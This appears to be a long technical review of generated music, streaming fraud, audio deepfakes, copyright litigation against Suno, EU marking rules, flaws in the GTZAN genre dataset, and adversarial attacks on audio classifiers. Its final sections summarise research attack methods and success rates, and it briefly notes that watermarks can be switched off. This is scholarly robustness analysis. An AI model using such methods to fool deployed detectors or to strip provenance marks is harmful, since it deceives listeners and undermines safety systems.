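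Few people listen to this music. Fully generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that 8% of streams across the whole catalogue are fraudulent. Streams of generated tracks are therefore far more likely to be fraudulent, but they do not account for most of the fraud. Even if generated tracks made up 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, their fraudulent streams would be about 2.6% of all streams, less than a third of the 8%.

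Most generated music never reaches a streaming service. Deezer receives 90,000 generated tracks a day, little more than 1% of the number Suno's users alone were making daily a year earlier.

Deezer has also tried to measure how much generated music people own without knowing it. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who stream music believed that their playlists contained none. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, contrasts this with Deezer's own data, in which nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 had at least one generated track. The two figures describe different groups of people, and the second is very sensitive to the detector's mistakes because a single flagged track is enough for a person to be counted. If the detector wrongly flags one human-made track in 1,000, a library of 1,000 human-made tracks has a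 63% chance of containing a flagged one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At one mistake in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%. The 57% could therefore be mostly real or mostly error, depending on a false-alarm rate that the survey does not give. Deezer also has an interest in the result because it licenses the detector to other companies.

### Fake listeners and copied voices

In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of generated songs. The indictment quotes a 2017 calculation in which Smith estimated that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, they would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. The streaming services would have noticed that many plays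 on a few songs. Spreading them over a huge catalogue attracted less attention, and a generator made such a catalogue cheap to produce.

No improvement in the generator's output would have prevented this fraud, because it did not depend on how the songs sounded. The checks that work against it are those on listeners. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it judges fake. In July 2026 it said it would also remove generated tracks that had been used for fraud or had not been played for six months.

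In voice fraud, the generated sound is what deceives the victim. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Also in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to thieves after a video call. The thieves had faked both the faces and the voices of senior colleagues, so the loss cannot be attributed to audio alone.

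In November 2026, the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights also filed separate suits against Suno over the artists' voice, image and likeness (Atkins, 2026, *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*). No court has yet ruled on those claims.

### Output that resembles protected songs

The most detailed finding about a music generator's output comes from the Munich Regional Court. On 31 July 2026 it largely upheld a claim against Suno by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, and Suno returned music in which the court recognised the originals. The court ruled out coincidence because the songs are long and complex. It found that versions 3.5 and 4 of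 the model had memorised them, meaning that the songs could be reproduced from the model.

Suno replied that its models contain only learned patterns and that the users' prompts caused any resemblance. The court called the prompts "simple and open-ended" and held Suno responsible. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions the court's description, since complete lyrics and a title identify a song quite precisely, and few people making their own music would enter them. This is a good objection to any claim that ordinary users often receive copies, but it does not explain where the melody came from, because GEMA's prompts did not include the notes.

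SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's account of the judgment, reports that GEMA used between four and 176 prompts per song to get copies from Suno. GEMA had also claimed that Suno made the songs available to the public at a time of the user's choosing, but the court rejected this because retrieving a song could take up to 176 identical prompts. The judgment is not final.

In the United States, the three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Several of those disputes have since ended in licensing deals. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Udio has settled with Universal and Warner. Under its agreement with Warner, Suno promised to replace its old models with licensed ones, and it stopped free-tier users from downloading their songs. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the musicians' union has sued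 both companies over the settlement money.

The dispute continued after Suno retired its old models. On 18 September 2026, nine days after v6 came out, Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Suno says it trained v6 on licensed music and on its users' creations and preferences. The labels answer that those creations came from models built on their recordings, so v6 learned from the recordings indirectly. Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* puts the possible damages at up to $9 billion, and Sony is seeking $4.5 billion from Udio over 30,000 songs. Both sums are the number of recordings multiplied by $150,000, the most that US law allows for wilful infringement of one work, so they are upper limits rather than estimates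 of the labels' losses.

US courts are unlikely to decide soon whether Suno's training was fair use. Suno has asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until it decides the first, and motions that could decide the first are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In Europe, the British society PRS joined a Danish claim against Suno in December 2026, Lennox reports in *UK Group PRS Alleges AI Music Co. Suno Violates Copyright* (2026).

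### Reliability without a right answer

A generator has no label for local robustness to preserve. Two very different pieces can both satisfy a request for a sad piano waltz, and a rule that forced the output to stay the same would remove the variety that users pay for. If g(p, z) is the sound that a generator makes from a prompt p and random numbers z, a requirement on it has the form

g(p, z) ∈ A, for every p in P and every z in Z,

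where P and Z are the prompts and random numbers covered and A is the set of acceptable outputs. The difficulty is in writing down A.

Speech comes closest to having a usable A. A sentence can be read in many voices and at many speeds, but the audio should contain all of its words and no others. In *FastSpeech* (2019), Ren, Ruan and colleagues gave 50 difficult sentences to two of the leading models of the time. One model skipped or repeated words in 24% of the sentences, and the other in 34%. Those models are long out of date, but the failure matters wherever one word can change the meaning, such as the "not" in "do not take with alcohol". A program can test for it by running speech recognition on the output and comparing the transcript with the text, but a proof built on that comparison would depend on the speech recogniser's accuracy.

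In music, the random numbers make even a well-defined failure hard to find. Suppose a certain prompt produces a copy of a protected song once in 176 attempts on average. A tester who tried it 100 times would have a 57% chance of seeing no copy. An attempt to prove that no copy occurs anywhere in Z would fail, because a single copy makes the property false. A company may learn more from an estimate of how often copies occur.

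Consent and ownership cause a deeper problem because neither is in the signal. A publisher that has licensed an actor's voice and a thief who has not could use the same model to produce the same waveform, and any test that uses only the waveform must give both recordings the same result. The same applies to a song that infringes copyright one month and is licensed the next. A verifier could take a table of permissions as another input and prove that the system refuses every unlisted voice, but someone would have to keep the table correct, and the system would have to recognise the voice.

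A company also cannot rely on its users to report these failures. The man who ordered the Biden calls had no reason to report the recording, because it was what he wanted. The calls harmed the president and the voters, none of whom had an account with the company or any reason to know which generator was used.

### What the law requires on marking

Listeners cannot reliably identify generated music by ear. In a 2025 test commissioned by Deezer, 97% of participants failed to tell two generated songs from a real one. Random guessing would label all three songs correctly one time in eight, so if passing required three correct answers, participants did worse than chance. Lawmakers have turned to marks that software can read.

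Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement. Suno launched v6 between 2 August and 2 December, so its deadline depends on whether a new model inside an existing service counts as a new system.

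Article 50 separately requires anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for evidently artistic or satirical work. An audio deepfake is a recording that resembles a real person or event and would falsely seem authentic. Breaches of the article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. China has required both a notice that people can perceive and a hidden label in the file since September 2025.

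Some of these duties translate into a property that a program could check, and others only in part.

| Duty under Article 50 | Property that could be checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mark generated audio | The provider's detector finds the mark in every output | Whether other companies' software can read it |
| Make the mark robust | The detector still finds it after every change on a stated list | Which changes belong on the list, and how strong they may be |
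| Tell people they are talking to an AI system | Every call begins with the notice | Whether callers hear and understand it |
| Disclose a deepfake | A notice accompanies the file | Whether the recording would deceive anyone, which decides if the duty applies |

The second row is the nearest to the local robustness of a classifier. If D is the detector and T is the list of changes, such as compression, trimming or added noise, the property is

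D(t(g(p, z))) = "marked", for every p in P, every z in Z and every t in T.

The Act specifies neither T nor a pass mark, so two providers could prove very different things and both claim a robust watermark. How well existing watermarks survive such changes has to be measured. The formula also doesn't cover false alarms, so a detector that labels every recording "marked" would satisfy it perfectly. A provider would therefore need a second requirement for human-made recordings.

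Google embeds SynthID, an inaudible watermark, in every track from the Gemini app, according to Yawili and Hamed Torres in *Gemini can now create music*. Suno has also committed to watermarking, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. But finding no SynthID in a song shows at most that Google's tools probably did not make it. A thief who runs an openly available voice model on his own computer can switch the marking off. The record industry's proposed labels, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", rely on artists, record companies and distributors to apply them voluntarily, and someone who uploads songs for fake listeners to play has a strong reason not to label them.

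## What counts as a correct label: audits of datasets and listening studies

Unlike a generator, a classifier has a stated correct answer for every test recording, the label someone assigned when building the dataset. Local robustness does not require the network's prediction to match that label, so whether a proof preserves a good prediction depends on how people chose the labels and what the network learned from them. Music researchers have studied both questions closely for genre, and many of their findings are discouraging.

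### Faults in the GTZAN dataset

GTZAN is a 2002 collection of 1,000 half-minute clips, 100 for each of ten genres. It became the most widely used public dataset for genre recognition, although it came without a list of artists or titles. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, found 100 published works that used it. Apart from his own, only five showed any sign that somebody had listened to the music. Sturm listened to every clip and identified all but 81.

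| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same excerpt more than once | 50 | A Queen excerpt in both rock and metal |
| Different excerpts from one recording | 21 | Two parts of a Vince Gill song in country |
| Different versions of one song | 13 | Metallica's "Enter Sandman" and a parody of it |
| Damaged sound | 14 | A reggae clip with 25 useless seconds |
| Doubtful label | 93, later revised to 52 | A zydeco song in country |

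Sturm used tags from the music site last.fm, rather than his own ear, to decide which GTZAN labels were doubtful. He collected the tags that users had given each song or artist, worked out which tags were typical of each GTZAN category, and looked for clips whose tags fitted their own category badly or fitted another at least as well. *The State of the Art Ten Years After* (Sturm, 2014) explains the revised method with "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun, a clip in the country category. Each tag has a score of up to 100, based on how many users chose it. The song's tags "zydeco" (100) and "cajun" (50) are typical of GTZAN's blues clips, so blues gets 150 votes. Country gets 16, from the single tag "country". Sturm concludes only that a classifier that answers "blues" may not be making a mistake, not that the song is blues.

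The two methods often disagree about which labels are doubtful. Sturm named 59 of his 93 cases in 2013 and all 52 in 2014, and only 30 clips appear on both lists. The first list includes all eight Simply Red clips in the rock category, and the second includes two. Both methods used the same tags, so most of the disagreement must come from the rule for scoring them. The number of wrong labels in GTZAN therefore depends on the method, but both methods give similar estimates of how a perfect genre recogniser would score against the existing labels, 94.5% with the first and 94.8% with the second. A classifier that scores higher may be reproducing the dataset's mistakes. Six published results came close to these scores, and Sturm attributes all six to badly designed evaluations.

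The two copies of the Queen excerpt, from "Tie Your Mother Down", sound essentially the same but have different labels, so any network that gives both the same answer, however good it is, must be wrong about at least one. If a verifier proves that the network answers "rock" for every input near this excerpt, a researcher who counts only clips that the network classifies correctly will count the proof for one copy and discard it for the other.

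### The same artists in training and testing

In GTZAN, nine artists account for all 100 blues clips, and Bob Marley accounts for 35 of the reggae clips. A network can therefore do well on the dataset by learning to recognise artists. If a researcher splits the clips at random into equal training and test halves, then for any test clip by a blues artist with eleven clips, the chance that the training half contains none of the artist's other ten is about 1 in 1,000.

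Sturm measured the effect by training five systems on random halves and then on halves that had no artists in common, which is known as artist filtering. The filter lowered the accuracy of all five systems by between 7 and 25 percentage points. Removing only the repeated and damaged clips made little difference except to a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy fell from 63% to about 60%. This classifier looks for the most similar training clips, so it gains when one of them is identical to the clip being classified.

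The filter also changed how systems compared. On random halves, a system called MAPsCAT significantly outperformed three simple ones. With the filter, its lead over two of the three was no longer significant, so the earlier result was poor evidence that its features were better suited to genre. Sturm concludes that the accuracies published for about 100 systems on GTZAN cannot be compared, because the faults help some systems more than others and nobody knows which. *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?* reports that accounting for repeated recordings and artists also dramatically changes the results of deep networks.

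MAPsCAT and SRCAM, another advanced system, scored 83% in earlier tests but below 56% with the artist filter. That comparison overstates the filter's effect, because the earlier tests used nine tenths of the clips for training and the filtered tests used half. With half the clips used for training in both cases, the filter lowered MAPsCAT's score by 25 points and SRCAM's by 22. An artist filter can also be stricter than an application requires, since a streaming service may want a tagger to recognise Bob Marley's voice on a reissue. But the filtered score is the relevant one for a company that wants to tag music by unknown musicians.

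### Testing for a "horse"

An artist filter removes one misleading cue, and researchers can look for others by altering the recordings. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not. The name comes from Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans had learned to start and stop tapping in response to small, involuntary movements by the questioner. He failed when he wore a blindfold or when nobody present knew the answer.

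The equivalent test for a music classifier has four steps.

1. Measure the system's accuracy on the original test recordings.
2. Choose a property that may coincide with the labels in this dataset without defining them, such as tempo, tuning or the sound of the recording equipment.
3. Change that property in the test recordings, but keep everything a listener would need to recognise the genre or rhythm.
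4. Run the same system again without retraining it.

If altering one property of the audio greatly reduces a system's accuracy, the system depended on that property. Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes a system that sorted music into seven rhythms, such as waltz and cha-cha, with 88% accuracy. In its dataset, each rhythm tended to have its own tempo. After slight changes of tempo, the system did no better than chance. Tempo is somewhat relevant to the label, because ballroom dances have customary speeds, but a slightly slow waltz still has three beats in a bar, so a system that recognised the rhythm would still have labelled it correctly.

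Another experiment tested a genre classifier that had an accuracy of 82% on ten genres. A program produced random compositions and kept those that the classifier confidently assigned to a genre. In a listening test, people could not recognise any of the genres. This is weaker evidence than the tempo test, because a classifier may label real songs sensibly and still assign absurd labels to sounds that no musician would produce. But it shows that a classifier's high confidence is not a sign that a listener would agree with its label.

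*A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) reports that three leading systems owed their excellent scores to such cues. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of recordings to test whether a genre classifier depended on the frequency to which the musicians had tuned. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, examined systems of the same type as MAPsCAT by altering the spectrum of the recordings. They traced part of the systems' success on GTZAN to sound below 20 Hz, which people can't hear and so can't use to judge genre.

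A "horse", a classifier that gets labels right by using the wrong cue, can pass a local robustness test. A verifier could prove that faint noise never changes the rhythm classifier's answer, but the classifier would still fail when a band played a little slower, because it relies on an estimate of tempo. Slowing a track by 1% delays a drum hit ten seconds in by a tenth of a second, or 1,600 samples at 16 kHz. Sample by sample, the slowed copy differs from the original about as much as two unrelated pieces do, so it lies far outside any small perturbation set and the proof doesn't cover it.

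The same difficulty affects studies of adversarial attacks. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) acknowledge GTZAN's faults but argue that these do not affect their experiments, which measure vulnerability rather than accuracy. This is partly reasonable, since an attack either changes the label or does not. But they shuffled the clips into training and test sets and do not mention an artist filter, so the networks they attacked may have been recognising artists rather than genres.

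Sturm does not think that every horse should be scrapped. A system that relies on tempo may be enough for making runners' playlists, and finding the cue that a system relies on shows its developers what to fix.

### How far listeners agree about genre

In *Scanning the Dial* (Gjerdingen and Perrott, 2008), listeners assigned excerpts of commercial recordings to ten broad genres, and did better than chance after hearing only a quarter of a second. That is too short for a melody or a rhythm, so they must have relied mostly on timbre. However, the label they gave a quarter-second clip agreed with their own label for a three-second clip only 44% of the time.

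Listeners may also use knowledge that is not about genre. Krumhansl (2010) found that people could name both the artist and the title of more than a quarter of popular songs from 0.4 seconds of sound. Someone who recognises Metallica can answer "metal" without judging how the guitars sound. A network that has learned to recognise artists does something similar, but listeners can usually explain the connection between artist and genre and apply the word "metal" to a band they have never heard.

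College students who heard three seconds of music chose the expected label out of ten about 70% of the time, and longer excerpts did not help. The same average could arise if every student chose the expected label on seven tracks in ten and none did on the other three, or if the students split 70 to 30 on every track. In the second case, no track would have an undisputed label. The distribution of disagreement across tracks matters more for verification than the average does, because a local robustness proof concerns one track at a time.

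### The claim of human-level accuracy

The 70% figure became a target for software. In *Convolutional Neural Network Achieves Human-level Accuracy in Music Genre Classification*, Dong (2018) trained a small network on log-mel spectrograms of GTZAN clips. The network labels three-second segments and averages its probabilities over each clip. It reached 70% accuracy on the test clips, which Dong describes as the first human-level result on a ten-genre task.

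The students and the network in this comparison took different tests. The students' figure comes from Perrott and Gjerdingen's experiment, whose genres included Latin, dance and R&B instead of GTZAN's disco, metal and reggae. Dong took the figure from a 2002 paper by Tzanetakis and Cook, who had warned that the different genres and recordings ruled out a direct comparison. The network also trained on half of GTZAN, and Dong does not mention an artist filter, so the training data probably included most of the test artists. The students had no examples from the dataset and had to guess what somebody else meant by each genre. They heard one three-second excerpt, while the network combined about 19 overlapping segments per clip.

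Sturm's survey lists many earlier systems that scored above 70% on the same dataset. Dong's test set had 300 clips, so chance could move the result by about 5 points either way. The network reproduced GTZAN's labels far better than the 10% expected from guessing, but its accuracy doesn't show that it classifies genre as well as a student does.

A fair comparison of listeners and classifiers would use new artists and give both the same excerpts, genres and examples. It would also need to report how listeners' answers were split on each track, because agreement with a single official label is a poor measure of ability when people dispute that label.

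### Sounds with a physical source

The label "siren" names the source of a sound, so people who disagree about whether a recording contains an ambulance siren can ask whoever recorded it, look at a video of the scene or go to the street. They cannot settle whether a song is rock or metal this way, because no further fact about the vibrations would decide it. Sturm's 2014 review discusses two theories that explain why. The musicologist Franco Fabbri defines a genre as a set of musical events governed by socially accepted rules. The literary scholar John Frow holds that works do not belong to genres, and that people use genres to interpret works in a particular context. On either view, the same recording can get a different genre label when the community or context changes.

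Networks can legitimately outperform listeners on environmental sounds because the labels don't depend on listeners' opinions. ESC-50, which Karol Piczak published in 2015, contains 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, taken from a website where people share recordings. Piczak had untrained volunteers classify the clips, and they were right 81.3% of the time, from 34.1% for washing machines to almost 100% for crying babies. Microsoft's BEATs model reached 98.1% in 2022, although the comparison is uneven because the networks train on 1,600 of the clips and the volunteers had no such practice. The person who recorded a washing machine knew what it was, so the label can be correct even when most listeners mistake the sound for something else. Researchers have since computed certificates on ESC-50, and its labels give them a firmer foundation than GTZAN's would.

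A sound can have a definite physical source and still be labelled incorrectly. AudioSet, Google's collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips, has 527 classes. Google estimated label quality by having people recheck ten clips per class. Fonseca and colleagues, who built a rival dataset called FSD50K, note that the estimated error exceeds 50% for about 18% of the classes. Ten clips give only a rough estimate. If 80% of a class's labels are right, a sample of ten will contain six or fewer right ones about one time in eight. Errors this common still matter for verification, because if a clip labelled "siren" contains only traffic, a proof that the network outputs "siren" for every input near that clip shows that the network is wrong on all of them.

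Sound datasets can have the same leakage as GTZAN. UrbanSound8K contains 8,732 short clips cut from about 1,300 longer recordings, or nearly seven per recording. Its creators divided the clips into ten groups, called folds, keeping all clips from one recording in the same fold, and they warn users not to reshuffle the clips. If a researcher reshuffles them and trains on a random nine tenths, a test clip with six others from its recording will almost certainly have at least one in the training set (the chance of having none is 0.1⁶, or one in a million). The network can then label the test clip by recognising the street, the microphone or the individual dog. Leakage would probably raise certified accuracy too, because a network tends to give higher scores to clips that resemble its training data, and a larger change to the input is then needed to change its answer.

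Sometimes a sound had a source but no evidence of it remains, as with the 771 New York gunshot alerts that police could neither confirm nor rule out. The classes are also partly conventional, since people decide where "siren" ends and "alarm" begins. Both are practical problems that a dataset's builders can reduce by keeping better records and defining the classes more precisely, though better records would not end a dispute about genre.

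### A track between rock and metal

Suppose that 55% of listeners call a track rock and 45% call it metal, and that a dataset's builders ask 20 of them and use the majority's label. The panel will choose rock with a probability of 59%, choose metal with a probability of 25%, and otherwise tie. If it chooses metal, a verifier will treat metal as the correct label. If a slight change to the track switches the network's output from rock to metal, the standard definition of robustness counts that as a failure, although nearly half the listeners would accept the new label. Training the network to resist the change would make it more robust without making its labels more correct.

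One reply is to specify a set of allowed labels L and require

class(f(x)) ∈ L, for every x in the perturbation set.

With L = {rock, metal}, the network may switch between the two but must never output "pop". This also resolves the Queen excerpt. The proof is slightly more complicated than before because it must show that the higher of the rock and metal scores always exceeds every other score, and rock may beat pop in one part of the input set while metal beats it in the rest. A verifier that looks for a single winning class will then fail, although it can succeed by dividing the input set. Someone must still decide how many votes a genre needs to be included in L. The property becomes easier to prove as L grows and is trivial when L contains all ten genres, so a result means little unless the researcher also reports the sizes of the label sets.

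The network could also abstain when its two highest scores are close. It would then be required to answer "rock" or abstain. A network that always abstains would satisfy this, so a researcher has to report how often it gives an answer. Abstention also works only if the scores are close for music that people find hard to classify, and the experiment with random compositions showed that a classifier can have high confidence in its label for music that listeners cannot assign to any genre. In a music catalogue, a person can tag the tracks on which the network abstains. For a siren detector in a car, abstaining has much the same effect as missing the siren unless the car slows down whenever the detector abstains.

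The third reply avoids the dispute about labels. If nobody can hear the difference between two copies of a track, no convention about genre can distinguish them, so the network should give both the same label, whatever the right one is. This is the best justification for local robustness in music. But the network can't be locally robust on every recording. A track that it calls rock can be blended into one that it calls classical in 64,000 equal steps, none of which changes any sample by more than about -90 dB, or roughly one level of 16-bit audio. The label starts as "rock" and ends as "classical", so at some step an inaudible change must alter it. Allowing the network to abstain solves this problem, because it can go from "rock" to no answer and then to "classical" without jumping directly between genres.

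A limit on the change per sample is also a poor definition of "inaudible". The sound below 20 Hz that Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues investigated can be too strong for a small perturbation set yet still impossible to hear. An engineer could instead define the perturbation set as all changes below 20 Hz, up to a chosen strength. Describing such a change to a 30-second clip takes about 1,200 numbers, while the clip itself has 661,500 samples at GTZAN's sampling rate. A system that relied on those frequencies would fail this test even if it passed a test with faint noise.

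## Attacks on music and sound classifiers

A researcher testing for a "horse" decides in advance what to change, such as the tempo, whereas an attack uses an optimisation program to search for a change that makes the classifier fail. The program usually finds a much smaller change.

Small deliberate changes to a recording can fool a classifier because their effects add up. A one-second recording at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples, and a network begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose that each weight has size m and that each sample may change by ε. Random noise raises the sum at some samples and lowers it at others, so its total effect is typically about √16,000 × εm, or 126εm. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the sum in the same direction, for a total of 16,000εm. Random noise would have to be 126 times as strong, or 42 dB louder, to have the same effect.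 Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, take this explanation from work on images by Goodfellow and colleagues. Although it covers only one weighted sum and not a whole network, it helps to explain why a classifier that copes well with hiss can fail on a much fainter deliberate change.

### Early attacks on genre classifiers

Kereliuk and colleagues used full knowledge of the weights to attack two kinds of genre classifier. One was a fully connected network that classified each 46-millisecond frame separately and averaged the results. The other was a convolutional network that processed 2.35 seconds of audio at a time. With an artist filter, both scored 63% on the Latin Music Database, a private collection of 3,229 tracks in ten genres.

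Kereliuk and colleagues then set the attack to make every answer wrong, however large the perturbation. The fully connected network's accuracy fell to 3%, with a perturbation about 1.3% of the music's amplitude (an average SNR of 37.8 dB). The convolutional network still got 21% right, even though the perturbation was about a third of the music's amplitude (an average SNR of 9.6 dB). They could not yet explain why the convolutional network was so much harder to fool.

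In another experiment, they made a network trained on GTZAN assign each of ten songs to each of the dataset's ten genres in turn, nearly always with high confidence. For example, they got the network to label the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" as classical, reggae or metal. The researchers could hear the changes but describe the distortion as very minor, with the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments unchanged. In the example they plot, the altered spectrum differs from the original mostly at high frequencies, which suggests that the network relied heavily on treble energy that has little to do with genre.

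### From an altered spectrogram back to a sound

In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks designed for photographs, to classify environmental sounds using spectrograms from ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. Four attacks borrowed from image research fooled both networks more than 90% of the time. However, the attacks altered spectrograms, and the researchers did not study waveforms, so the result does not show that an actual sound would fool the networks.

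An altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound, because neighbouring frames share samples. If each frame overlaps the next by half, the second frame consists of the second half of the first and the first half of the third, so it cannot contain a tone when both are silent. An attack that changes cells independently can still add a tone to the second frame, and the network will process the result like any other input.

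Koerich and colleagues used spectrograms of five-second clips from GTZAN. Each clip has 110,250 samples, and its plain spectrogram, made without mel filters, has 431 × 257 = 110,767 cells. Because the spectrogram has 517 more values than the waveform, a spectrogram altered at random almost certainly matches no waveform exactly. Their mel spectrograms have only 431 × 64 = 27,584 cells, so the count alone does not rule out a match. But the mel filters discard detail, which has to be made up to produce a waveform that fits.

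Both kinds of spectrogram also omit phase, the point each tone has reached in its cycle when a frame begins. The Griffin-Lim algorithm estimates the missing phases by repeatedly converting between spectrogram and waveform. Kereliuk and colleagues avoided most of the problem by reusing the original recording's phase and converting to a waveform and back at every step of the attack. This kept the altered spectrogram close to one a real signal could produce.

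Koerich and colleagues altered plain spectrograms, reducing a network's accuracy from 76% to 17% with a one-step attack and to 12% with an iterative one. They then rebuilt the waveforms using the original phase and tested them on a second network, which takes waveforms as input. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 28% with the one-step attack and to 33% with the iterative one. Much of the effect therefore remained after the conversion, even though the attacker had never used the second network. Some was lost, but it is unclear whether the conversion or the change of network was responsible, because the researchers do not report testing the rebuilt waveforms on the first network.

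The iterative attack's perturbations had an average SNR of 20.2 dB, just above the 20 dB at which, according to an earlier study, noise becomes imperceptible. Koerich and colleagues played pairs of clips to four people over desktop speakers, and the listeners generally noticed a difference in every pair. Most called it a small background noise, and it did not affect which genre they heard. Rebuilding the audio can't have caused the noise, since unattacked clips had an SNR above 90 dB after rebuilding. With mel spectrograms, even unattacked clips had an SNR of only 8.7 dB after rebuilding, and the researchers did not test the second network on them.

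These results affect what a proof over spectrograms is worth. If the perturbation set includes grids that match no sound, the proof is still valid for the grids that do. But a verifier may return a counterexample that no microphone could record, although the property holds for every real sound. A worse problem arises when the set leaves out real sounds. Let F be the front end, B the set of altered waveforms that matter, and S the set of spectrograms in the proof. The proof covers those waveforms only if

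F(x) ∈ S, for every x in B.

Setting the same limit for every cell of a log-mel spectrogram can easily break this condition, because a faint hiss may move a nearly silent cell past the limit. A verifier can avoid this by starting from the waveform and including the front end in the proof.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks target larger, pretrained networks. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (Su, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on detectors that mark when each sound in a recording starts and stops. The attacks tried to insert or delete a three-second event, such as an alarm, without changing the rest of the detector's output. The targets were ATST-SED, a pretrained transformer, and an older recurrent network.

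Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a generator to produce each perturbation in a single pass instead of running a new search for each clip. The generator takes less than seven milliseconds per clip and works on an audio codec's compressed form of the sound. Their targets include CNN14, a pretrained convolutional network, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which they tested on spoken commands.

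Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIA*, found the passages that mattered most to a genre classifier and replaced them with newly generated music.

| Attack | Classifier and recordings | Effect | Average SNR | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kereliuk and colleagues | Fully connected network, ten songs | Nearly every song given all ten genres | 26.8 dB | Very minor distortion |
| Koerich and colleagues | Waveform network, GTZAN | Accuracy 78% to 28% | 14.6 dB | Noticed a difference in every pair |
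| Su and colleagues | ATST-SED, everyday sounds | 92% of targeted frames changed | 13.6 dB | – |
| Liu and colleagues (MAIA) | Genre classifier, GTZAN | 93.5% of attacks succeeded | – | Rated 3.8 out of 5 |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | CNN14, UrbanSound8K | Accuracy 86% to 0.9% | – | – |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Audio Spectrogram Transformer, spoken commands | Accuracy 98% to 3% | – | – |

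Su and colleagues compute the SNR over the whole clip, but their perturbation lasts only as long as the targeted event, so the SNR makes the attack seem quieter than it is. For a three-second event in a ten-second clip with evenly spread energy, an overall SNR of 13.6 dB means about 8 dB during the event, where the perturbation has roughly 40% of the sound's amplitude. They also conclude that the recurrent detector is more robust than the transformer because the attack changed only 82% of the recurrent detector's targeted frames. But they allowed changes of up to 0.05 per sample against the transformer and only 0.02 against the recurrent detector, so the louder perturbation may explain the difference.

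Bhattacharya and colleagues report neither an SNR nor a listening test. They compare their attack with several others, but only two of those have a stated limit on the change to the waveform, so the comparison does not show which attack is strongest at a given loudness. They also do not report how often the classifiers fail on clips that have only passed through the codec, which itself alters the sound slightly. The near-total failure of both networks is striking, but it is unclear how small a change caused it.

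MAIA's 93.5% success rate was measured with full access to the classifier. When the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs, 77.9% of attacks succeeded and the listeners' rating fell to 3.3. The same results table lists the classifier's accuracy under the full-access attack as 46.6%. If 93.5% of all test clips had been misclassified, accuracy would have been 6.5%, so the two figures must describe different sets of clips.

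None of these experiments involves an audio-language model, which uses words to answer questions about a recording. Attacks on such models need a different definition of success, because a question may have several correct answers.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a rough guide to what people hear. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate how similar 18,000 altered clips sounded to the originals. The rank correlation between SNR and the ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their clips included pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%, which change nearly every sample but leave a tune easy to recognise. SNR may therefore work better for comparing two levels of the same noise than the 0.18 suggests.

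### Three threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can control. In all the experiments above, the attacker has **digital access** and can set every number in the file or spectrogram that the classifier receives. With **playback**, the attacker controls only a loudspeaker. The air, the surroundings and the microphone alter the sound before it reaches the classifier. In **ordinary degradation**, there is no attacker, and compression, reverberation, gain or background noise changes the sound.

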